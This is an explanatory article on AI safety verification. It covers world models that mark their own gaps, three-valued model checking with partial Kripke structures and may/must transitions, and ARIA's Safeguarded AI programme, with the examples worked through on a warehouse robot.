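# Explicit ignorance in world models used to verify AI safety

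## World models, safety proofs and the situations a model leaves out

A world model with explicit ignorance describes the world and records where its makers had no information. These records matter because every safety proof about an AI system relies on a description of the world in which the system acts. If that description leaves out a dangerous situation, the proof can still succeed and the danger goes undetected. If the model marks its gaps, the checking procedure can return "unknown" in some of these cases, depending on what is missing and whether anyone recorded that it was missing.

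### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to produce proofs of this sort. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Their methods differ considerably, but they share three components. The world model is a mathematical or learned description of how the AI's outputs change the world. The safety specification states formally which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the specification against the world model and returns a verdict with a proof or a bound. In one of the paper's examples, the AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The system must show for each sequence that the risk of harm stays under a conservative limit.

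The strongest verdict is a proof that the system never violates the specification in the model. If nobody can find such a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is enough. The definition also allows an estimate that converges to a bound as the amount of computation increases.

Researchers seek safety proofs because testing provides limited evidence. Testers who attack a system before release can find failures, but finding none proves little. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

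Safety proofs use a world model because most harm from an AI system comes from the effects of its outputs. Without a world model, a verifier can relate inputs only to outputs, for instance by showing that a program never prints a password. A world model lets the verifier relate inputs to outcomes, but the guarantee then holds relative to the model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, says that formal guarantees "are only as good as the model" and that their consequences in reality depend on how well the model describes reality.

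The definition of guaranteed safe AI includes a criterion meant to limit that dependence. Dalrymple and colleagues write that every future effect relevant to safety "should be modelled (and – if feasible – conservatively overapproximated)" in the world model. A model overapproximates the world when it allows everything that can happen in the world, and possibly things that can't. A proof that covers every behaviour the model allows therefore also covers every real one.

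This requirement is the right one, but it falls on the people who build the model. The verifier has only the model, so it cannot check whether they complied. The wording is also circular, because which effects bear on safety is itself a fact about the world, and modellers cannot judge the relevance of an effect they have never heard of.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if someone built it successfully:

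- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and its makers test whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.
- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have audited in full.
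- Level 4: the world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. An abstraction is a smaller model in which one abstract state stands for many concrete ones, and it is sound, roughly, when it leaves out none of the behaviour underneath.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

One system can mix levels. Engineers might treat its sensors at Level 5 and its dealings with people at something much weaker.

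Omissions threaten these levels in different ways. The paper acknowledges that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations, so a learned simulator may make firm predictions about situations missing from its data. An audit can miss whatever the auditors do not think to look for. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics do not supply. Only Level 5 avoids the problem, because it requires a specification to hold in every imaginable world, but few interesting specifications about the physical world can.

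For this reason the paper also requires a world model to represent its domain of applicability (the conditions under which its assumptions hold) and the epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) about its various parts. A small calculation in the paper shows how a guarantee can account for this uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent, which is a weak guarantee. The calculation also needs a value for ε, and nobody has grounds to choose one for a situation the modellers never thought of.

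Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for this approach. The first is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems sound, but it covers only the assumptions that somebody noticed making. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker because it suggests only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the dangerous system, and not that we would have one that a verifier can use and a human can audit.

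### Who pursues it

The paper's seventeen authors come from companies, non-profit institutes and universities, including Oxford, Berkeley and MIT. Several had their own agendas, which the paper groups under one name. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want hardware and software with proofs that extend down to the physical level. Yoshua Bengio wants neural networks that estimate a probability distribution over theories of the world. Sanjit Seshia works on verifying whole systems that include neural networks.

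Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run a programme along these lines, called Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024. It has £59m in funding and is due to end in late 2027. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the paper's first author, led it at the start. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper", a layer that lets an AI's output through only with a mathematical guarantee attached. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

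That plan has since changed. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18m into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had beaten expectations, so many of the abilities a dedicated team would have worked on were likely to arrive anyway. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she adds that the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

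As of December 2026, the applications of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme centre on cybersecurity. Its overview page lists eight new projects sharing £22m, and ARIA has dropped a planned second round of work on systems that combine software with physical processes. Ammann cites an earlier success in security, an American programme in which components with formal proofs, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attack by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

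The change of field moves the problem of omissions but does not remove it. For software, much of the world model is a threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. An attack outside that statement can succeed even if the proof is correct. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, which is still open to proposals, ARIA therefore asks teams to state their threat models and assumptions clearly. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proving, and wants tools that help people find the hidden ones.

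Work on richer world models also continues. The thesis calls for a modelling language that can express both Bayesian uncertainty, which a probability distribution represents, and Knightian uncertainty, for which no single probability can be justified. ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows active theory teams at Oxford, York, Birmingham and elsewhere, but some projects have closed, including one at Edinburgh on the programme's core representation.

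### States, transitions and a warehouse robot

A very small world model can show how an omission makes a proof go wrong. Such a model consists of *states* and *transitions*. A state is a snapshot of the situation at the level of detail the modeller has chosen. A transition is a possible step from one state to the next, and s → t means that t can follow s. *Atomic propositions* are basic statements that are either true or false in each state. A *path* is an infinite sequence of states that begins at the starting state and follows the transitions.

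Safety properties often take the form "on every path, always p", where p is some proposition. In temporal logic, the logic of statements about how things unfold over time, this is written AG p, with A for "all paths" and G for "globally". To check it on a finite model, the verifier collects the starting state and every state reachable from it, then checks p in each one. The property is true if p holds in all of them. If p fails in any state, the route to that state is a counterexample, which an engineer can inspect.

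The example is simplified from *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), a research agenda for agents that verify their own learned models. In the paper, a delivery agent trained on the main corridor of a warehouse finds a rarely visited shortcut that promises a high reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe. But the route is used by forklifts the agent has never seen, and the agent can collide with one unless the verifier marks the route as uncertified. Delgrange wants the agent to "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", though only the requirement to avoid collisions matters here.

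In the simplified version, a robot goes from a depot to a delivery point, either by a corridor that people have observed many times or by a shortcut that nobody has observed. The proposition "clear" holds in states where the robot is not in a collision. The requirement is AG clear.

| State | Possible next states | "clear" | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot | corridor, shortcut | true | observation |
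| corridor | delivery | true | observation |
| shortcut | delivery | true | assumption |
| delivery | delivery | true | observation |

The transition from "delivery" to itself is there only so that the path can continue after the robot arrives. The people who filled in the first three columns know what is in the last one, but an ordinary two-valued model cannot represent it. The verifier therefore collects four states, finds "clear" true in each, and passes the robot. The proof is valid, but the robot could still take the shortcut and drive into a forklift.

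A more cautious modeller could enter "false" for the shortcut or, as in overapproximation, split it into two states, one clear and one with a collision, and let the depot lead to either. In both versions AG clear is false and the verifier rejects the robot. (A robot whose program only takes the corridor would still pass, because it could never reach the shortcut.) Rejecting the robot avoids injuries, but the counterexample looks the same as it would if staff had watched forklifts crash in the shortcut every week. That would be a reason to close the route, whereas a lack of observations is a reason to inspect it. A modeller who assumes the worst about every unobserved place will also approve very few robots.

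### Marked gaps and unmarked omissions

The remaining option is to enter "no information" for the shortcut. This creates a *marked gap*, a place where the model itself records that information is missing. A model with such entries is a *partial model*, and a verifier that works with three truth values can use these entries to return "unknown".

An *unmarked omission* is a state, a transition or a kind of harm that is missing with no record that it is missing. The table above omits the state in which the robot hits a forklift in the shortcut, and it has "true" where it should mark the omission. It would be no better if the modeller had forgotten the shortcut entirely. Or suppose the robot blocks a fire exit while waiting at the delivery point. The model has no proposition about exits and the specification covers only collisions, so verification would miss this even with a flawless map of the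 building.

Attackers have exploited omissions of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attacks that defeated formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware they ran on. A proof about a program usually assumes that memory holds what the program wrote there, and a model with this assumption has no state in which memory holds something else.

### Ignorance and randomness

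Ignorance about the unobserved shortcut is different from chance, and writing a probability into the model would confuse the two. Suppose staff had counted the traffic and found that a forklift blocks the shortcut on one trip in a hundred, independently each time. The outcome of any single trip would be random, but the model would not be missing any information. A verifier could calculate that the robot has about a 39 per cent chance of meeting at least one forklift over fifty trips, and the operator could decide whether to accept that risk.

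If nobody has counted the forklifts using the shortcut, the modeller has no measured probability to enter. Writing "one half" to express total ignorance makes a definite claim about the traffic, and the verifier will treat it as a measurement. Ignorance also differs from randomness in that more observation can reduce it. A month of watching the shortcut would show roughly how often forklifts pass, but not when the next one will come.

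Computer scientists have an older way to leave out a probability, called nondeterminism. The model lists several possible behaviours without likelihoods, and the verifier must check the specification against every one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling people, whose behaviour is too complex to capture in a model that is both accurate and readable. The split shortcut was an example. Nondeterminism protects against every behaviour on the list, but the list does not show why an entry is there. "Forklifts sometimes come through" and "nobody has checked for forklifts" produce the same two branches, so a verifier that receives only the branches will return the same answer for both.

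## How a partial model yields true, false or unknown

Once a modeller enters "no information" for the shortcut, the verifier has to evaluate "clear in every reachable state" with one value missing, so it needs rules for combining truth values when some are unknown. Most work on partial models uses rules that the logician Stephen Kleene introduced in 1938 and returned to in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, Kleene was reasoning about computable functions that give no output for some inputs, and he used a third truth value for the cases where the output is undefined.

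### Kleene's three values

Kleene's strong three-valued logic adds the value unknown, written ⊥, to true and false. Its tables for "and" and "or" are:

| and | false | ⊥ | true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **false** | false | false | false |
| **⊥** | false | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| **true** | false | ⊥ | true |

| or | false | ⊥ | true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **false** | false | ⊥ | true |
| **⊥** | ⊥ | ⊥ | true |
| **true** | true | true | true |

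"Not" swaps true and false and leaves ⊥ unchanged. With the values ordered false < ⊥ < true, "and" gives the minimum of its two values and "or" gives the maximum.

A false part therefore makes an "and" false even if the other part is unknown. If the corridor is blocked, "the corridor is clear and the shortcut is clear" is false whether or not the shortcut is clear. Logicians also use weak tables, in which the third value stands for nonsense and any statement with a nonsensical part is nonsense. With those tables, a single unknown part would leave the whole requirement without an answer, even if the verifier had already found a collision elsewhere.

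The third value can mean different things under the same tables. The philosopher Graham Priest read it as "both true and false". *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) uses it for robot tasks that are still running, with false for failure and true for success. In a partial model, ⊥ means that the model lacks the information needed to determine whether a statement is true or false.

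Fitting (1991), in *Kleene's Logic, Generalized*, explains why the tables suit this reading. Ordering the three values by truth puts ⊥ in the middle, while ordering them by knowledge puts ⊥ below both true and false, since learning more could turn it into either. Kleene's operations also respect the knowledge order, so a result that is already true or false stays the same when an unknown input is settled. A verifier can therefore safely give a definite answer about an incomplete model whenever the tables produce one.

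Fitting also writes the values as intervals between 0 and 1. False is [0, 0], true is [1, 1] and unknown is [0, 1]. The interval for "and" runs from the smaller of the two lower ends to the smaller of the two upper ends. The lower end can be read as the value if every gap turns out badly, and the upper end as the value if every gap turns out well. "Not" reverses the interval, so the worst case for a statement is the best case for its negation.

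### Partial Kripke structures

Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (1999), brought Kleene's values into model checking, the automatic checking of a property against all the behaviour of a model. They worked at Bell Laboratories on systems with far too many states for a tool to visit. A tool can explore part of such a system, but its answer then has no obvious bearing on the rest. Their remedy was a model with explicit gaps, the *partial Kripke structure*, which has three components:

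- S, a set of states.
- R, the transitions, a set of pairs (s, t). Every state has at least one successor.
- L, a labelling that gives each atomic proposition p in each state s a value L(s, p), which is true, ⊥ or false.

If no label is ⊥, this is an ordinary Kripke structure, like the two-valued warehouse table. The value of a longer formula in a state s comes from the labels by minimum and maximum:

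- AX φ, "φ holds in every next state", is the minimum of φ over the successors of s.
- EX φ, "φ holds in some next state", is the maximum of φ over the successors of s.
- AG φ, "on every path, always φ", is the minimum of φ over s and every state reachable from it.
- A(φ U ψ), "on every path, φ holds until ψ does", takes three steps. For each position on a path, find the minimum of ψ at that position and φ at all earlier positions. The maximum of these numbers over all positions is the value of the path. The minimum over all paths is the value in s.

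"Until" is the hardest of these to compute, because an unknown near the start of a path may stop mattering later. Bruns and Godefroid give a path that begins with these three states:

| Position | φ | ψ | Minimum of ψ here and φ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | ⊥ | true | true |

The maximum of the last column is true, so "φ until ψ" is true on this path. A verifier that stopped at the first ⊥ would have given the wrong answer. The ⊥ for φ at position 2 doesn't affect the answer, since φ only has to hold before ψ does. If φ were unknown at position 1, however, the last entry and the answer would both become ⊥, whatever came afterwards.

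### The warehouse with its gap marked

In the warehouse, "clear" is now ⊥ in the shortcut and true in the other three states. If the robot may take either route, all four states are reachable, so AG clear at the depot is the minimum of the values of "clear" in those states (true, true, ⊥ and true). That minimum is ⊥, so the verdict is "unknown".

Suppose the operator then confines the robot to the corridor, which removes the transition from the depot to the shortcut. The reachable states are now the depot, the corridor and the delivery point, and AG clear is true. The gap is still in the model, but no path leads to it. The robot can start work in the corridor while somebody inspects the shortcut.

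If staff had seen collisions at the delivery point, the minimum would be false despite the gap, and inspecting the shortcut could not change that.

Other requirements give other answers on the same model. Let "delivered" be true at the delivery point and false elsewhere. "Clear until delivered" is true along the corridor and ⊥ along the shortcut, so it is ⊥ overall. "Eventually delivered", written A(true U delivered), is true for both routes because both lead to the delivery point and the requirement does not involve collisions.

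That last verdict ought to worry the operator, since a robot that has just hit a forklift may not deliver anything. The arithmetic is correct, but the modeller marked as unknown only whether the shortcut is clear. What happens next to a robot that enters it is also unknown, yet the model still has a definite transition from the shortcut to the delivery point.

Bruns and Godefroid's method for half-explored systems would repair this. It adds one state that stands for everything unexplored, where every proposition is ⊥ and the only transition leads back to the same state. Every transition the tool has not followed leads there. If the modeller redirects the transition out of the shortcut to such a state, "eventually delivered" becomes ⊥ as well. For software, a tool can add these transitions automatically, because the program text determines which steps it has skipped. A warehouse has no program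 text, so a person has to notice that the shortcut needs such a transition.

### Two ordinary checks

Bruns and Godefroid proved in *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) that an ordinary two-valued verifier can produce three-valued results in at most two runs, once with every gap resolved unfavourably and once with every gap resolved favourably.

Negation complicates this slightly. If a requirement contains "not clear", setting an unknown "clear" to false makes "not clear" true, and the supposedly pessimistic run would be making a favourable assumption. The procedure therefore begins by removing negations:

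1. Put the formula in *positive form*. Push each "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of a proposition. "Not (a and b)" becomes "(not a) or (not b)", and "not (a in every next state)" becomes "(not a) in some next state". Then replace each "not p" with a new proposition that has the opposite label to p in every state, or ⊥ where p is ⊥.
2. Run the *pessimistic check*. Set every ⊥ to false, for the old and the new propositions alike, and give the result to an ordinary verifier. If the formula holds, the verdict is true.
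3. Otherwise run the *optimistic check*. Set every ⊥ to true instead. If the formula fails even now, the verdict is false.
4. If the formula failed the pessimistic check and passed the optimistic one, the verdict is unknown.

The two runs compute the lower and upper ends of Fitting's interval. Changing a label from false to true never makes a formula in positive form fail where it held before, so any formula that passes the pessimistic check also passes the optimistic one.

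Applied to "always clear", the procedure gives the same verdicts as the direct calculation:

| Warehouse | Pessimistic check | Optimistic check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either route allowed | fails | passes | unknown |
| Corridor only | passes | not needed | true |
| Either route allowed, known collisions at the delivery point | fails | fails | false |

In the first row, the failed check also produces the usual counterexample, which is the path from the depot to the shortcut. That path ends at the gap, so the operator can see which place to inspect.

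In a state where "clear" was ⊥, the pessimistic copy of the model makes both "clear" and its opposite false, which is impossible in a real warehouse. The method is conservative, and it sometimes produces an "unknown" that closer analysis could have avoided.

Relabelling the model takes time proportional to its size, and two checks take at most about twice as long as one. For CTL, the temporal logic that includes AX, AG and "until", the running time grows with the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states and transitions, as in ordinary model checking. The 1999 paper gives a CTL algorithm that combines both checks in a single search. The 2000 proof also covers much richer logics, including LTL, which describes single paths.

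One alternative is to check every *completion*, a full two-valued model made by setting each unknown to true or false. A partial model with n unknown labels has at least 2ⁿ completions, so twenty unknown labels give more than a million.

### Unknown transitions

A partial Kripke structure can have unknown labels, but its transitions are definite. Sometimes, though, we don't know whether a transition exists. Suppose a fire door leads from the corridor to a loading bay where staff have often seen collisions. The bay's label is certain, but nobody knows whether the door is locked.

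*A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) had already introduced a suitable model, the *modal transition system*, for a different purpose. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) explains the problem it addressed, using the example of a measuring device. One specification requires the device to receive a request, poll its sensor and report the value. Another requires it to poll its sensor and log the value. With only one kind of transition, each specification rules out steps that the other requires, so no device can satisfy both. A modal transition system therefore has two kinds. A *must-transition* is a step that every implementation has to offer, and a *may-transition* is a step that an implementation is allowed to offer. Every must-transition is also a may-transition. If the first specification allows logging without requiring it, and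 the second does the same for requests and reports, one device can satisfy both.

For a designer, a step that is allowed but not required leaves a choice open. In a world model the same notation can record ignorance, and Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *On The Expressiveness of 3-Valued Models* (2003), read it as three truth values. The existence of a must-transition is true, the existence of a may-transition that is not a must-transition is ⊥, and the existence of any other transition is false. They also study a model that allows gaps in both labels and transitions, the Kripke modal transition system. "In every next state φ" then has these values:

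- It is true if φ is true in every state that a may-transition leads to.
- It is false if φ is false in some state that a must-transition leads to.
- It is ⊥ in all other cases.

In the corridor, a must-transition leads to the delivery point, where "clear" is true, and a may-transition leads through the fire door to the bay, where "clear" is false. So "clear in every next state" is ⊥, because the bay is a possible next state but the door to it might be locked. AG clear is therefore now ⊥ even for the robot that keeps to the corridor. If a check shows that the door is locked, the modeller deletes the may-transition and the verdict returns to true, and if the door is open, the transition becomes a must-transition and the verdict is false.

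The two-check method still works. In Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* (2013), the pessimistic check follows all may-transitions and the optimistic check follows only must-transitions. This suits requirements about all paths, because an extra path can violate such a requirement but can't help satisfy it. For a claim that some path exists, an extra path can help, so the two checks must swap transitions. The general definition in Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik's *On the Consistency, Expressiveness, and Precision of Partial Modeling Formalisms* (2010) makes this switch. It counts "φ in some next state" as true only if a must-transition leads to a state where φ is true, and doesn't rule it out as long as a may-transition leads to a state where φ might be true.

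Someone whose tool accepts only partial Kripke structures can translate unknown transitions into unknown labels. Godefroid and Jagadeesan make a "must" copy and a "may" copy of each state, both with the state's original labels. A must-transition leads to the "must" copy of its target, and a transition that is only a may-transition leads to the "may" copy. A new proposition, p_must, is true in all "must" copies and ⊥ in all "may" copies. They also change the formula, replacing "in every next state φ" with "in every next state, if p_must then φ", where "if a then b" means "(not a) or b".

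In the corridor example, the value of "if p_must then clear" at the "must" copy of the delivery point is the maximum of false and true, which is true. At the "may" copy of the bay, it is the maximum of ⊥ and false, which is ⊥. The minimum of these two values is ⊥, as before. If the door had been a must-transition, the value at the bay would have been the maximum of false and false, and the answer would have been false.

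The translation takes linear time and at most doubles the number of states. Translations also exist in the other direction, so the formalisms are equally expressive and a modeller can choose whichever is convenient. I expect the combined version to be the most convenient for a world model, since people are ignorant of both states and the transitions between them.

The rule that every must-transition is also a may-transition prevents contradictions. Without it, a modeller who combined one inspector's report that the fire door is always open with another's that it is always locked could enter a step that is required but not allowed. Antonik and colleagues show that such a model may have no implementation. Wei and colleagues let formulas on models of this kind take a fourth value, "inconsistent", which means that information conflicts, whereas ⊥ means that it is missing.

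### Compared with assuming the worst

Engineers who know little about an environment usually build a nondeterministic model that overapproximates it, according to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for modelling people works this way, and each behaviour on their list may itself involve chance.

For a requirement such as "always clear", the worst-case method and the pessimistic check both treat every unobserved place as dangerous and every doubtful door as open. Exactly the same robots pass both, and the robot that may use the shortcut fails both, so an operator who wants only a yes or a no gains nothing from the third value, "unknown".

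Worst-case analysis gives the same answer whether a robot is known to be unsafe or just not known to be safe. Godefroid points out that a conservative model can prove that a property holds on all paths but cannot in general establish that the real system violates it, because the offending path may be one that the modeller added to be safe. An optimistic check separates the two cases. If the requirement fails even when every gap is resolved in the robot's favour, the known facts are enough to show that the robot violates it. If the requirement passes this check, the worst-case refusal is due to missing information.

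Partial models can use nondeterminism for behaviour that really varies and keep ⊥ for behaviour that nobody has studied. Suppose staff in one warehouse have seen workers step in front of the robot on some days and stay out of its way on others. Both outcomes are real possibilities, so the modeller draws two must-transitions, and "always clear" is false. In a second warehouse, nobody has recorded what the workers do, so stepping in front of the robot is only a may-transition, and the verdict is unknown. A purely nondeterministic model has the same two branches for both warehouses.

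A verifier could recover some of this from the list of behaviours alone by checking each behaviour separately and reporting the results. The specification might hold for all of them, none or some, and the mixed case would resemble "unknown". But the result would be mixed in both warehouses, and each added person multiplies the number of combinations.

Worst-case modelling can also lead a verifier to approve an unsafe system, which is a more serious weakness for safety. Wei and colleagues note that overapproximation is sound for properties of all paths, such as the absence of errors, but that claims that some path exists need the opposite, a model with fewer behaviours than the real system. Suppose the robot must always have a route to a refuge where it can stop without blocking anyone, and the only refuge is behind another door that may be locked. A worst-case model includes every conceivable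 transition, so it includes the one through this door. The verifier then finds the route and approves the robot, even though the robot may have no refuge it can reach. In the partial model, passing through the door is a may-transition, so the verdict is "unknown".

Godefroid reports that existing techniques can build a three-valued abstraction of a program with the same amount of computation as a conservative one. For a world model, the main extra work is probably human, because somebody has to decide whether each entry is based on evidence.

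## When an omission is reported and when it passes unnoticed

A definite verdict on a model with marked gaps is useful only if it still holds once somebody fills the gaps. Bruns and Godefroid proved that it does if the real system is a more complete version of the model. A forgotten transition can break that condition, and the verifier's output looks the same whether or not the condition holds.

### Comparing models by completeness

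Take a state s in one model and a state t in another. Bruns and Godefroid define when t is at least as complete as s, using the order of truth values in which ⊥ lies below both true and false. Three conditions must hold:

- Matching labels: every proposition has the same value in t as in s, except that a proposition with the value ⊥ in s may have any value in t.
- No invented transitions: for every transition s → s′ there is a transition t → t′ such that t′ is at least as complete as s′.
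- No missing transitions: for every transition t → t′ there is a transition s → s′ such that t′ is at least as complete as s′.

The definition refers to itself because the successors must also satisfy it. Bruns and Godefroid therefore take the largest relation that meets all three conditions. This makes t at least as complete as s unless following the transitions from both eventually leads to a mismatch. To compare two models, one compares their starting states.

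If the warehouse model marks "clear" as ⊥ in the shortcut, changing that label to true or false gives a more complete model. Replacing the shortcut with two states, one clear and one with a collision, also gives a more complete model, because each can pair with the original ⊥ state. A more complete model can therefore have far more states than the partial one, as any real warehouse does.

By the theorem, t is at least as complete as s exactly when every formula true at s is also true at t and every formula false at s is also false at t. Only formulas that are unknown at s can therefore have a different value at t.

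Each of the two conditions on transitions makes a different verdict reliable. If the model is missing no transitions and "clear in every next state" is true in it, the statement is also true in the real system, because every real transition has a counterpart in the model that leads to a state with the same label. If the statement is false in the model, some transition there leads to a state where "clear" is false, and the real system has a matching transition as long as the model contains no invented ones. The same argument, repeated along each path, applies to "always clear".

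The most important condition for safety is therefore that no transition is missing, because a verdict of "true" on "always clear" depends on it. On this requirement, an invented transition can at worst make the verifier reject a safe robot.

The words "exactly when" mean the theorem also applies in the other direction. If the real system is not at least as complete as the model, then at least one formula has a definite value in the model and the opposite value in reality. This formula need not be the safety requirement, and it may concern something nobody cares about, but the verifier cannot tell which formula it is.

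### One state for everything unexplored

For software, Bruns and Godefroid's method for partially explored programs always meets the condition, because every transition the tool did not follow leads to a single state, s⊥, where everything is unknown and which loops back to itself.

One state, s⊥, can stand for millions of unexplored ones because every state of every model is at least as complete as s⊥, as Bruns and Godefroid point out in their later paper. The labels match because ⊥ allows any value. The loop at s⊥ adds no transition that the real system lacks, because every real state has at least one successor to pair with it. It also omits none, because it can pair with anything the real system does next. This means s⊥ covers the program even if it crashes, runs for ever or does something its programmers didn't foresee.

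Bruns and Godefroid say the loop models the assumption that unexplored states cannot lead back to explored ones, but their guarantee holds without it. Explored states are also at least as complete as s⊥, so a program that returns from an unexplored state to an explored one still fits the model.

Someone building a model by hand can also add transitions to s⊥, and can add them freely. Each one pairs with any real transition out of the same state, and there is always at least one. An unnecessary transition to s⊥ makes the model less informative but never makes it wrong.

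An older device does a similar job for models in which each transition carries the name of an action. The *divergence predicate*, which Bruns and Godefroid take from work by Milner in 1981, is a flag on a state and an action. It warns that some transitions for that action may be missing from the state. The flag changes how the verifier evaluates two kinds of formula:

- "Some transition for this action leads to φ" is the maximum of the values of φ in the recorded next states and ⊥. It can be true or ⊥, but never false.
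- "Every transition for this action leads to φ" is the minimum of those values and ⊥. It can be false or ⊥, but never true.

Suppose the model has no transition for turning left at the depot. Unless the modeller has flagged that action, the verifier concludes that the robot cannot turn left there. A flag is more selective than a transition to s⊥, because the modeller can flag turning left without flagging driving forward.

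Bruns and Godefroid stress that an unknown label does not have the same effect as this flag, because the transitions from the state remain definite. That was why the robot in the shortcut counted as certain to deliver even if it had just hit a forklift.

### Three omissions in one warehouse

Suppose the depot has a second door that leads to a shortcut where the robot can hit a forklift. As in the earlier example, the robot also blocks a fire exit whenever it waits at the delivery point. The verifier's report depends on which of these facts the modeller has left out, and how.

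A modeller who has seen the second door but never opened it can draw a transition from the depot to s⊥. The reachable states are then the depot, the corridor, the delivery point and s⊥. "Always clear" is the minimum of true, true, true and ⊥, so the verdict is unknown. This modeller only had to notice that the robot could leave the depot by a route nobody had examined, and did not have to think of forklifts. The verdict would be the same if the door led to a staircase or a wet floor, because s⊥ covers all of them.

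If the modeller never noticed the door, the model includes only the corridor. The reachable states are the depot, the corridor and the delivery point. "Clear" is true in each, so the verdict is "true", which is wrong for the real warehouse. The theorem does not protect against this error because the real transition from the depot to a collision has no counterpart in the model, where the only transition out of the depot leads to the corridor. If no forklift ever used the shortcut, the verdict would happen to be right, but not because of the proof.

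Another modeller maps every route, finds the second door and welds it shut. This model also contains only the depot, the corridor and the delivery point. It is identical to the model whose author forgot the door, so the verifier returns the same proof. This time "always clear" is true. The robot still blocks the fire exit, but the verifier can't give a verdict on that, not even "unknown", because the model has no proposition about exits from which to build a formula.

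| What the modeller left out | Trace in the model | Verdict on "always clear" | Is the real warehouse at least as complete as the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lies behind the second door | transition to s⊥ | unknown | yes |
| The second door itself | none | true, but wrong | no |
| The fire exit | none | true, and right | yes |

The last row is the most awkward for the theory because the definition of completeness compares only the propositions on the modeller's list. If the list leaves out whether the exit is blocked, a warehouse with a blocked exit and one with a free exit are equally good completions of the model, and every definite verdict holds in both. The theorem still applies in full, even though someone could die in a fire because the exit is blocked.

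The state s⊥ cannot help with this, because it assigns ⊥ only to propositions on the list. If the modeller adds "exit free" to the list and gives it the value ⊥ at the delivery point, the fire exit becomes a marked gap, and the requirement "always clear and exit free" comes out unknown. But this works only if the modeller has thought of exits and whoever writes the specification has included them, since a proposition doesn't affect any verdict unless a requirement mentions it.

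### Why a missing transition needs grounds

A modeller worried about omissions might draw a transition to s⊥ from every state. The resulting model can't miss a transition, but it is nearly useless for verifying safety. Because s⊥ is reachable from every state, the minimum that gives the value of "always clear" always includes a ⊥. The verdict can be false, if staff have seen collisions, or unknown, but no amount of studying the warehouse can make it true unless the modeller removes transitions.

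Some other verdicts still hold, such as "The robot can reach the delivery point", which requires only one known route. Such a model can therefore be used to prove that the robot can deliver and, where a known route leads to a crash, that it can crash, but not that it will not crash.

Adding a transition to s⊥ is always sound, so soundness alone does not tell the modeller when to stop adding them. A modeller who leaves one out is making the substantive claim that nothing can follow that state except what the model lists. A lack of evidence to the contrary is a poor reason to make that claim.

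There are sometimes good grounds for leaving a transition out of a model. A program's source code determines every possible next step, at least while the hardware works. A wall or a welded door rules out a route, and a robot's controller may have no command that would take it through a door. Counting uneventful trips gives weaker support. If a robot completes a thousand trips without leaving the corridor, and the trips are independent and the conditions constant, an operator can be 95 per cent confident that it leaves on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of trips. That limits how often the robot might leave, but it does not justify deleting the transition from a model meant to prove that it never does.

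The state s⊥ at least makes the claims easier to review. The original warehouse table has four states and sixteen possible transitions. It lists five, and by omitting the other eleven it implicitly claims that they cannot happen. A table with a thousand states has a million possible transitions, and no reviewer would go through the absent ones individually. If the modeller instead has to decide for each state whether anything else could follow, a reviewer has a thousand decisions to check, which is still a lot of work but feasible for a team.

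A modeller can also include what is known about the unexplored region. Suppose a mechanical governor keeps the robot at or below walking pace everywhere. Then "slow" can be true in s⊥ while everything else stays ⊥. "Always slow" is provable even if every state has a transition to s⊥, because it holds along every path, including those nobody has explored. The proof doesn't require a map of the building, but it depends on the governor working in places where nobody has tested it.

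### Representing things nobody has thought of

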